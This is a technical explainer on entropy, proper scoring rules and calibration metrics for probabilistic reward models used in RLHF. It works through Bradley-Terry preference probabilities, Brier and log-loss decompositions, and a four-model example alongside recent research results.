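# Entropy, Scoring Rules and Calibration Metrics for Probabilistic Reward Models

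## What a probabilistic reward model predicts and what it can be checked against

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response is. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a training algorithm updates the LLM to make high-scoring responses more likely. They also use them in best-of-N selection, where they sample N responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Both uses need a reward model because most requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer key that a program could check against, and paying people to judge every response in a training run would be too expensive.

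Most reward models output a single number, while a probabilistic reward model outputs a probability, an interval or a full distribution. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue for the probabilistic kind because a single number doesn't show where the reward model is unreliable. A language model in training tends to drift into those unreliable regions, where scores rise but responses don't improve. They propose lowering the reward wherever the distribution is wide, which helps only if the width tracks real uncertainty. Proper scoring rules and calibration error test this kind of claim by comparing predictions with observations, while entropy measures only the spread of a prediction. Before applying these measures, one has to establish what the output predicts and whether that can be observed.

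### From rewards to preferences

Training data for reward models usually consists of pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the rewards of the two responses into the chance that the first one wins:

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are 2.0 and 0.8, the gap is 1.2, e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, and p is 1/1.30, or 0.77. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

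*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the formula by assuming that each response has a latent utility, which is its reward plus a random term from a fixed bell-like distribution (the Gumbel). The response with the higher utility wins the comparison. The annotator's click records only which utility was larger.

An ordinary reward model, which gives each response a single score, already makes probabilistic predictions, but only about pairs of responses. It can represent uncertainty about a pair only by putting the two scores closer together. It therefore predicts a probability near 0.5 both for two equally bland responses and for two responses that people are evenly divided over.

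### The kinds of output

The simplest probabilistic output is the preference probability, which a model can produce without first assigning rewards to the responses. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to compare two responses and write out the probability that the second is better.

Other models attach a distribution to each single response. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the distribution runs over ratings from 1 to 9. The design adds no new parts to the language model. A prompt asks for a rating, and at the position where the rating would appear the language model already assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The method takes the probabilities of the nine digits, discards the rest, and rescales the nine so that they sum to one. Writing p₁(s) and p₂(s) for the probabilities that the two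 responses receive rating s, the chance that the first outscores the second is

P(first > second) = Σₛ p₁(s) · [p₂(1) + … + p₂(s − 1)]

Suppose one response has probability 0.2 of being rated 6, 0.5 of 7 and 0.3 of 8, and a second has probability 0.4 of 5, 0.4 of 6 and 0.2 of 7. The probability that the first is rated higher is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.78. The probability that the second is rated higher is 0.04, and the remaining 0.18 is the probability of a tie. The formula counts ties for neither response, so its output is not quite a preference probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, test a symmetrical alternative, the probability of superiority, which subtracts the chance of losing from the chance of winning. Here it is 0.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.87 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is the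 same as splitting the ties evenly.

When an application needs one number per response, the ordinal model reports the mean rating, which is 7.1 and 5.8 in this example. Using the most likely rating instead produces many ties, and accuracy in the model's tests fell by 8.7% to 17.5%. Wang and colleagues found that the mean also beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons for LLM judges with no special training for distributions. They also found that the spread depends heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the average standard deviation of its rating distribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 if it answered immediately and 0.039 if it wrote out its reasoning first. A narrow distribution over rating tokens may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the response.

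A Gaussian reward model outputs two numbers per response, a mean and a standard deviation. With means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the preference probability is

p = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Means of 2.0 and 0.8 with standard deviations of 1 give 0.80. If both standard deviations rise to 3, the same means give 0.61. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a close relative, in which they draw both rewards from their Gaussians, put the gap through the sigmoid, and average over many draws.

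Ensembles are another way to get an interval. Developers train several reward models, or several small output layers on top of one shared model, and measure how much their rewards differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, takes the mean of the members' rewards and adds and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. The reward intervals then imply bounds on the preference probability. If the two rewards are 2.0 ± 0.3 and 0.8 ± 0.3, the largest plausible gap is 1.8 and the smallest is 0.6, so the preference probability lies between 0.65 and 0.86.

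Reward models can also score solutions to tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates outcome reward models, which score the final answer, from process reward models, which score the intermediate steps. Developers often read the score of a partial solution as a success probability. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) define this as the probability that a given language model, continuing from the partial solution, reaches the correct answer. This probability depends on the solver, since a strong model may be likely to complete a half-finished proof that a weak model has almost no chance of completing. The process reward model, however, does not take the solver's identity as an input. This may be one reason Park and colleagues found even leading process reward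 models too optimistic, especially with weaker solvers and harder problems.

Their own model outputs quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. A 10% quantile of 0.3 means that the model gives a 10% chance that the success probability is 0.3 or less. Training treats each level separately, so the 90% quantile can come out below the 50% one, which no real distribution allows. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) avoid such crossings in *Distributional Process Reward Models* by learning the whole quantile function at once, in a form that can only rise.

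### What anyone can observe

The reward these models predict is latent, so it can't be observed directly. The available records are clicks, ratings and votes from annotators, and right and wrong answers from programs. An evaluator can score a reward distribution directly only when one of these records is on the same scale as the distribution. Otherwise, the evaluator has to convert the distribution into a preference probability and score that.

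The conversion loses information, and Fang and colleagues prove how much for the Gaussian case. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every preference probability unchanged. Means of 20 and 8 with standard deviations of 10 give the same 0.80 as before. The two models can't be distinguished with any amount of preference data, so a stated standard deviation of 10 can be right or wrong only once something else fixes the scale.

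Two yes-or-no labels per response are enough to determine the scale. Suppose a response clears a lower quality bar, at 0, with probability 0.84, and a higher bar, at 1, with probability 0.5. Under a Gaussian, the second probability implies a mean of 1, and the first then implies a standard deviation of 1. Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated theirs with other reward models and LLM judges. Their model therefore recovers the scale of those scorers.

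Ratings look more promising because, when a person gives a response 7 out of 9, an evaluator can check how much probability the model had put on 7. In its basic form, though, the ordinal model learns only from preferences, and that training pushes the preferred response towards 9 and the other towards 1, whatever a human would have rated them. Its developers therefore added a second training method that uses coarse quality labels, with "bad" covering ratings 1 to 3, "normal" 4 to 6 and "good" 7 to 9. They checked calibration on the same three tiers because they considered single ratings too noisy. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, contains only aggregated scores. An average of several people's ratings cannot show whether a model correctly predicts how much those ratings vary.

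Success probabilities are the easiest to check. The evaluator has the language model finish the partial solution many times and estimates the probability as the fraction of attempts that end correctly. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses 16 attempts per partial solution in one of its experiments. If the true success probability is 0.5, the rate observed over 16 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.125, and its 10% and 90% quantiles are 5/16 and 11/16. To match the observed rates, even a model with the correct probability would need to output a range of about 0.31 to 0.69. When quantile models are trained on such rates, part of the width of their predicted ranges comes from sampling noise.

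Preferences are the most common record. Li and colleagues define the true preference probability as the chance that an annotator drawn at random from some population prefers the second response. A single label can't confirm or refute a prediction of 0.7 for one pair, so most evaluations pool many pairs with similar predictions. For example, they might take a thousand pairs with a prediction of 0.7 and check whether annotators preferred the second response in about 70% of them. The alternative is to collect several labels per pair and use the share of votes as an estimate. With ten annotators and an evenly split population, that share has a standard deviation of 0.16. Li and colleagues collected ten votes per test pair from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which they gave randomly chosen personas. Because this population is simulated, matching it closely does not establish that a model's predictions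 match people's preferences.

### Noise in the labels and ignorance in the model

A reward model can give a response a 0.6 probability of being preferred either because 60% of people prefer it, or because nearly everyone agrees but the model has seen too little data to tell which response they prefer. The statistical literature calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (label noise) and the second epistemic (model ignorance), and more training data reduces only the second.

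There is strong evidence for label noise, including evidence that people are inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on a user's personal history, asked ten participants to judge the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 58.6% when the first preference had been slight and 73.9% when it had been strong. The sample is small, and a change to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. If someone independently picks their favourite with probability p each time, they will agree with themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds roughly to a p of 0.8.

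Disagreement is more common between different people. Jha reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Even among the 2,885 pairs on which each group was internally unanimous, which were the easier ones, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. All this disagreement is noise to a model that has no information about who is judging, but it is not purely random. Choosing different annotators changes the true preference probability, so a model that is right about one population can be wrong about another.

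*RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble, in which the variance of the label equals the variance of the members' predictions (ignorance) plus the average label variance implied by each member's prediction (noise). If every member outputs 0.6, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and all of it is noise. If half the members output 0.95 and the other half 0.25, the average is still 0.6 and the total still 0.24, but about half of it is ignorance. Someone who sees only the average cannot distinguish these two ensembles, even with the label and any score computed from the two.

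Gaussian reward models are harder to interpret in this respect. *RewardUQ* adopts the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has one fixed true reward and all the noise is in the choice between responses, so any spread in the reward represents ignorance. Other work puts noise into the reward itself, and the same Gaussian then describes disagreement among people. Sun and colleagues tested their Gaussian model for both. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, its uncertainty measure rose until half the labels were wrong and then fell, as expected, because a dataset with every label reversed is perfectly consistent. The same measure was 48% to 110% higher on legal, mathematical and foreign-language data unlike the training set than on familiar chat data. Because the measure responds to both causes, we cannot tell from a high value which one is responsible.

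### Four example models

We can compare metrics using a small invented example in which the true probabilities are known. In each response pair, people are more likely to prefer one response, called the favourite. They prefer it with true probability 0.9 in half of the pairs, the clear ones, and 0.6 in the other half, the close ones. If people judged these pairs twice, independently, they would agree with themselves 67% of the time, so there is about as much noise as in the three-day experiment.

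| Model | Probability for the favourite, clear pairs | Probability for the favourite, close pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 75% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% |
| C | 0.99 | 0.9 | 75% |
| D | 0.9, but 0.000001 on a few | 0.6 | 73.4% |

Model A outputs the true probabilities. Model B has the right average but does not distinguish clear pairs from close ones. Model C distinguishes them but is overconfident about both. Model D matches A except on 2% of all pairs, all from the clear half, where it gives the favourite a one-in-a-million chance of being preferred. Under Bradley-Terry, that probability corresponds to a reward gap of 13.8 in the wrong direction.

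Accuracy, which *RewardUQ* also calls the win rate, is the share of pairs in which the model gives more than half of the probability to the response that the annotator preferred. Models A, B and C always give the favourite more than half, so they are right in 90% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones, or 75% overall. No model can do better, because the remaining 25% is label noise. Accuracy is therefore the same for the model that gives the true probabilities, the one that cannot tell clear pairs from close ones, and the one that gives exaggerated probabilities. On the 2% of pairs that Model D gets badly wrong, it is right 10% of the time instead of 90%, which lowers its overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The drop would be the same if it had given the favourite a probability of 0.49 on those pairs instead of one in a million.

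## Scoring rules: grading a prediction against what happened

Unlike accuracy, a scoring rule can distinguish Models A, B and C because it uses the probability itself. A scoring rule is a formula that takes a predicted distribution and the actual outcome and returns a number, which evaluators average over many predictions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats that number as a reward, so higher is better. Most later work, like the formulas below, treats it as a loss, so lower is better.

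Scoring rules come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to hedge by announcing a probability other than the one they believed. Reward models raise the same problem. Training moves a model towards the output with the best average score, so if a false probability scores better than the true one, the model will learn to output the false one.

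### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the true probability of an event is q and the model reports p. A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, reporting p = q minimizes the expected score. It is strictly proper if no other report does. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) states the condition for properness for whole distributions as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected score of the report P when outcomes come from Q.

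For a yes-or-no prediction, the Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the reported probability, and it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Li and colleagues extend this proof to models that write out a probability, which may differ each time. The expected score then rises by the variance of the reports. If the true probability is 0.6 and a model writes 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its average report is correct, but its expected score is 0.04 higher (worse) than if it always wrote 0.6.

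Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. The absolute error |p − y| has the expected value q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is linear in p, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless q is exactly one half. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets the proof as an exercise. On a close pair, where q is 0.6, the expected error is 0.48 for a report of 0.6 and 0.40 for a report of 1. Over all the pairs in the example, the overconfident Model C has an average absolute error of 0.264, which is lower than the 0.330 of Model A, which outputs the true probabilities. Averaging the probability that a model gave to the observed label has the same flaw, since this average is one minus the average absolute error.

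Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Reporting the true probability maximizes a model's expected accuracy, but changing a reported 0.6 to 0.99 leaves accuracy unchanged. Selecting models by accuracy therefore neither rewards nor penalizes exaggerated probabilities.

Gneiting and Raftery show that the rule (m − y)² + s² is also improper. It scores a Gaussian prediction with mean m and standard deviation s by adding the squared error of the mean to the predicted variance, with lower scores being better. Any model can therefore improve its score by reporting a standard deviation of 0, however uncertain the outcome y is.

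### Formulas for each kind of output

Which rule to use depends on what the model outputs and what the evaluator can observe. In the table, Fₖ is the predicted probability that the rating is k or lower, F(x) is the predicted probability that the value is x or lower, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Output | Observation | Scoring rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
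| Preference probability p | Which response won | Brier score | (p − y)² |
| Preference probability p | Which response won | Log loss | −ln p if y = 1, −ln(1 − p) if y = 0 |
| Probabilities for several unordered outcomes | Which outcome occurred | Many-outcome Brier score | Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)² |
| Distribution over ordered ratings 1 to K | A rating y | Ranked probability score | Σₖ (Fₖ − 1[y ≤ k])², for k from 1 to K − 1 |
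| Distribution over a continuous quantity | A value y | Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx |
| A quantile r at level a | A value y | Quantile (pinball) loss | a(y − r) if y ≥ r, (1 − a)(r − y) if y < r |

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A prediction of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it doesn't. The same formula works for any number of outcomes, and it is strictly proper. Ordinary reward models are also trained by minimising log loss, since maximising the probability of the observed preferences is the same as minimising −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the reward for the response the annotator preferred and r₂ is the reward for the other.

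The many-outcome Brier score is the version Brier published. It suits questions such as which of four responses is best. Each yⱼ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. The score runs from 0 to 2, because putting all the probability on a wrong outcome adds 1 for that outcome and 1 for the outcome that occurred. With only two outcomes, it is exactly twice the two-outcome score, so Brier's own example, ten rain forecasts with a score of 0.19, would score 0.095 in the form that most machine-learning papers use. Readers comparing Brier scores from different papers need to check which form each one uses.

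The many-outcome Brier score and log loss both ignore the order of ratings. Suppose an annotator rates a response 7 out of 9. One model gave probability 0.5 to a rating of 7 and 0.5 to 8, and another gave 0.5 to 7 and 0.5 to 1. Both get a Brier score of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.693, although the first model was much closer. The ranked probability score treats the rating as a series of yes-or-no questions (is it 1 or lower, is it 2 or lower, and so on) and adds up their Brier scores. It gives the first model 0.25 and the second 1.5. Some authors divide the sum by the number of questions.

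The CRPS does the same for continuous quantities, with one yes-or-no question for every possible threshold. For a Gaussian, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that needs no integration:

CRPS = s · [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], where z = (y − m)/s

Here φ is the density of the standard normal and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. If the predicted mean is 2 and the observed value is 3, a prediction with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.60 and one with a standard deviation of 3 scores 0.83. A prediction of 2 with no spread scores 1.00, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. Scores are in the units of the predicted quantity, so they change when those units do.

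Evaluators can also apply log loss to continuous predictions by using the predicted density at the observed value. But if the observations are whole-number ratings, a model can lower its loss without limit by putting tall, narrow spikes of density on the whole numbers. Gneiting and Raftery note that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition. Evaluators can prevent it by scoring the cumulative distribution, as the CRPS does, or by restricting the model to the ratings that can occur.

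Pinball loss applies to models that output quantiles, such as the process reward model of Park and colleagues. Suppose the model's 10% quantile for a success probability is 0.3. If the observed value is 0.5, the loss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the observed value is 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The loss is nine times as large when the observed value is below the quantile as when it is the same distance above, so the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the value that the outcome falls below 10% of the time. Averaging the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the CRPS.

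Two quantiles define an interval, and Gneiting and Raftery derive a proper score for it. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the loss is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. They tested three methods for making 95% intervals on 100,000 simulated forecasts, and all three covered the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79 and a loss of 10.64, while intervals from the true distribution had an average width of 4.00 and a loss of 9.55. The narrowest intervals had a lower average width because they shrank to a point exactly when uncertainty was greatest. A check of only coverage and average width would have favoured the method that produced them.

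The interval score, the CRPS and the pinball loss require an observation on the model's own scale. An evaluator who has only preferences can therefore use only the Brier score or log loss, applied to the preference probability that the rewards imply.

### What a score consists of

Every proper score has an expected value of the form entropy plus divergence, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain. The entropy part depends only on the truth and is what a perfect model would score. The divergence part is the extra cost of reporting something else. For the Brier score, these are the two terms in the proof above, q(1 − q) and (p − q)². For log loss, they are the Shannon entropy of the truth and the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

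entropy = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

divergence = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the four-model example, the entropy of the truth is 0.325 nats for a clear pair and 0.673 for a close one, or 0.499 on average. All four models are scored against the same truth, so their expected scores differ only in the divergence.

| Model | Entropy of the truth | Divergence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
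| A | 0.499 | 0 | 0.499 |
| B | 0.499 | 0.063 | 0.562 |
| C | 0.499 | 0.228 | 0.727 |
| D | 0.499 | 0.242 | 0.741 |

An evaluator with real data doesn't know q and can't calculate this split. Forecasters therefore use another one, which needs only predictions and outcomes. Group the predictions by their value, so that group k contains a share wₖ of the data, has the prediction pₖ, and has the observed frequency oₖ. If ō is the overall frequency, then

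Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty for the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the groups separate cases with different outcomes, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score of a model that always predicts the overall frequency.

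| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.1650 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.0491 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2141 |
| D | 0.0162 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.1812 |

Model B is worse than Model A only in resolution, and Model C is worse only in reliability. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but never improve resolution. Replacing every 0.99 from Model C with 0.9, and every 0.9 with 0.6, turns it into Model A. No such replacement helps Model B, because its output doesn't indicate which pairs are clear. Model B has a better Brier score than Model C, but Model C would be the better choice for a developer with enough labelled data to correct it.

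The formula treats "the favourite wins" as the event, which is possible only because the example states which response is the favourite. In real data the order of the two responses is usually random, so the first response wins about half the time and the uncertainty term is 0.25. Model A's resolution is then 0.085 and Model B's is 0.0625, while their Brier scores stay at 0.165 and 0.1875. Resolution and uncertainty figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both code the outcome the same way. Applying the formula to a model that outputs a different probability for every pair also requires binning its predictions, as does computing calibration error.

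*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this split from the Brier score to proper scores in general. For log loss in the example, the uncertainty term is the entropy of the overall frequency, 0.562, which is also Model B's score. Model A's resolution is 0.063, the amount by which its score improves on Model B's.

The Brier score ranks the models A, D, B, C from best to worst, while log loss ranks them A, B, C, D. Both rules are strictly proper, so both rank the true probabilities first, but propriety doesn't determine how a rule ranks imperfect models. Gneiting and Raftery describe one reason for the difference. Every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum over simple decisions, in which someone acts if the probability is above a threshold c. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. Log loss gives them weight 1/(c(1 − c)),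 which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. Log loss therefore depends far more on whether very small probabilities are right, which is why model D's few one-in-a-million predictions matter.

The choice of rule also affects training. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned models that predict numerical columns in data tables and found that changing the training rule changed performance across the evaluation rules. Training on a rule did not always produce the best result on that rule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every strictly proper rule would lead to the same distribution.

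### Why a perfect model does not score zero

Model A predicts the true probabilities exactly and still has a Brier score of 0.165, because each label is either 1 or 0. On a close pair, it predicts 0.6, so its squared error is 0.16 when the favourite wins and 0.36 when it loses. The average is 0.24, which is the lowest any prediction can achieve. When models are scored against single labels, the minimum Brier score is the mean of q(1 − q) over the pairs, where q is the true probability, and the minimum log loss is the mean entropy of the true probabilities. These minimums make up most of each model's score in the example, including 0.165 of Model C's Brier score of 0.214.

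Scores on real human votes also stay well above zero. *OSCAR* (2026) compares how well three methods of scoring candidate responses from LLM judgments predict individual human votes on 80 prompts. Their log losses were 0.569, 0.560 and 0.561, compared with 0.693 for predicting 0.5 every time. We can't tell from these numbers how much room for improvement remains, because the lowest achievable loss depends on how much the voters disagree. If the votes were as noisy as those in the four-model example, a perfect predictor would score 0.499.

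The lowest possible score is different on benchmarks with correct answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its main metrics for groups of LLM judges and reward models. One of its datasets is JudgeBench, in which 350 response pairs have an objectively correct winner. If those labels are right, q is 0 or 1 for every pair and a perfect model would score zero. A Brier score of 0.165, the best possible on the pairs in the example, would leave a lot to improve on JudgeBench.

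Evaluators can lower the floor by collecting several votes per pair and using the share of votes as the target. If m independent annotators vote and s is the share who choose the favourite, then

E[(p − s)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/m

The model's own error stays the same, but the noise is m times smaller. With ten votes per pair, the four models score as follows.

| Model | Single labels | Shares of ten votes | True probabilities |
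|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.165 | 0.017 | 0 |
| B | 0.188 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.214 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| D | 0.181 | 0.033 | 0.016 |

The differences between the models' scores are the same in every column, apart from rounding, but the ratios vary. Model C's score is 30% higher than Model A's on single labels and four times as high on shares of ten votes. A percentage improvement in the Brier score therefore depends partly on how noisy the targets are.

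Log loss, by contrast, has a floor that remains 0.499 however many votes there are, because its usual formula for a vote share, −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p), is the average log loss over the individual votes. The floor falls only if the evaluator subtracts the entropy of the observed share, which turns the loss into a divergence. Even then, a perfect model in the example would score 0.05 to 0.06 nats with ten votes, not zero.

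*Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which adjusts LLM judges to match the distribution of human ratings, uses both kinds of target. It fits one comparison method with the Brier score against the histogram of ratings, and another with log loss over individual annotations. Both methods estimate the true distribution, but their losses have different scales and different lowest achievable values.

Success rates estimated from repeated sampling contain sampling noise, as vote shares do. Suppose a language model has a 0.5 chance of completing a partial solution correctly, and the evaluator estimates this chance from 8 attempts. Sampling noise alone then adds 0.25/8, or 0.031, to the mean squared error of a process reward model that predicts exactly 0.5. With 16 attempts, it adds 0.016. A process reward model's error could therefore appear to fall by 0.016 only because the evaluator drew more samples.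 The noise is zero for problems that the solver always or never completes, so the lowest achievable expected error is higher on a test set with many problems of medium difficulty than on one with mostly very easy and very hard problems.

Majority labels cause a more serious problem, because they change which prediction is best. Suppose ten people vote on each pair and the evaluator keeps only the winner, dropping ties. On close pairs, where each voter prefers the favourite with probability 0.6, the favourite wins 79% of the ten-person votes that aren't tied. On clear pairs it wins more than 99.9%. Against these labels, Model A has a Brier score of 0.095 and the overconfident Model C scores better, at 0.079. The Brier score is still proper, but it now rewards predicting the chance that a response wins a ten-person vote, when the purpose was to predict the chance that one person prefers it.

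Scores are comparable only on the same data with the same kind of target. Gneiting and Raftery note that a forecaster in a place with steady weather can have the better score without being the better forecaster. Comparing models on identical cases also makes small differences easier to detect. In *OSCAR*, the 95% interval for the first method's log loss extends 0.035 below the estimate, which is much more than the 0.0083 gap between the first two methods. But the interval for the gap itself begins at 0.0022, so it excludes zero.

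People often try to compare scores across datasets using the skill score, which is the improvement over a reference model as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. The result depends heavily on the reference. Model A's skill is 12% if the reference always predicts 0.75 and 34% if it always predicts 0.5. The calculation also treats a score of zero as achievable, which it isn't when labels are noisy. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

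### Training raters to match a distribution of preferences

Li and colleagues used scoring rules both to train and to evaluate their automated raters, which are language models that write out a preference probability. They trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B in two ways, each using 50,000 simulated votes. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and trained the model to write the share of votes. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each and gave the model a reward based on a scoring rule.

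One reward was one minus the Brier score, 1 − (p − y)². The other was the logarithm of the probability given to the observed vote, with probabilities clipped to the range 0.001 to 0.999 so that no single reward could be extremely negative. An answer without a readable probability received the lowest possible reward. The model was never given a share of votes in this setting. Single votes are enough because, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected reward is highest when the model outputs the true share.

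The test set had 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. The mean squared error (MSE) in the table compares predictions with vote shares, while the Brier score uses majority labels and leaves out ties. The untrained baseline is the probability the model gives when asked for one. Temperature scaling takes the probabilities the untrained model assigns to the two verdicts and makes them all more or less extreme by the same factor, fitted on separate data.

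| Method | Gemma MSE | Gemma Brier | Qwen MSE | Qwen Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 0.126 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.228 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.165 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.114 | 0.139 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.147 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.110 |

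The Brier reward gave the best results on both models. Li and colleagues report that their methods reduce MSE by 18% to 51%, which matches a comparison with the untrained baseline. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only one number, is a tougher comparison. The Brier reward's MSE is 9% lower than temperature scaling's on Gemma and 24% lower on Qwen. On Gemma, temperature scaling has a slightly lower expected calibration error (0.083 against 0.088), but the trained model agrees with the majority on 87% of pairs, compared with 81% for temperature scaling. This suggests that training Gemma mainly improved resolution, which temperature scaling can't improve.

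These errors are still large. Sampling noise in a share of ten votes can add at most 0.025 to the MSE, so at least 0.051 of the best model's 0.076 is its own error. Its root-mean-square error against the true share is therefore roughly 0.23 to 0.28. The Brier column is harder to interpret, because scoring against majority labels rewards predictions more extreme than the true shares.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the larger number of distinct prompts. A further experiment supports this explanation. When they trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, it did better than the untrained model but worse than the version trained on 50,000 prompts. They suggest that the log reward did worse than the Brier reward because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable, but they did not test this separately.

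They also tested the raters on human judgments. On PandaLM, which has about 1,000 pairs with three expert annotators each, Gemma with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Agreement measures whether the rater picks the right winner, and three votes per pair give only a rough idea of the true share of people who prefer each answer. The other human test used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Voters preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 in 43.4% of comparisons, and the closest trained rater predicted 36.6%. A rater could match that overall rate exactly and still give the wrong probability for most pairs.

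## Bounded and unbounded scores: what each hides

Model D ranks second among the four example models by Brier score but last by log loss. The rankings differ because Model D gives the favourite a one-in-a-million chance on 2% of pairs. The favourite wins nine in ten of these pairs, and each time the Brier score is almost exactly 1, its maximum. The log loss is −ln(0.000001), or 13.8, and would be higher for a smaller probability. These pairs account for a tenth of Model D's Brier score and a third of its log loss.

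Bickel (2007) points out in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that with two outcomes the two rules rank predictions for a single pair identically, since both improve as the probability given to the actual outcome rises. They can disagree only about averages, where a few large errors can outweigh many small ones. If Model C gives the favourite 0.9 on a close pair and the favourite loses, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.30. One of Model D's failures therefore counts as much as 1.2 of these errors under the Brier score and six under log loss.

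The two rules usually give similar rankings when no probabilities are extreme. Bickel compared them on exam answers from 1,030 Stanford students, who assigned a probability to each of four options on 15 questions. The rank correlation between the students' total scores under the two rules was 0.991. But the course graded the exams with the logarithmic rule, which gave students a strong reason to avoid probabilities near zero.

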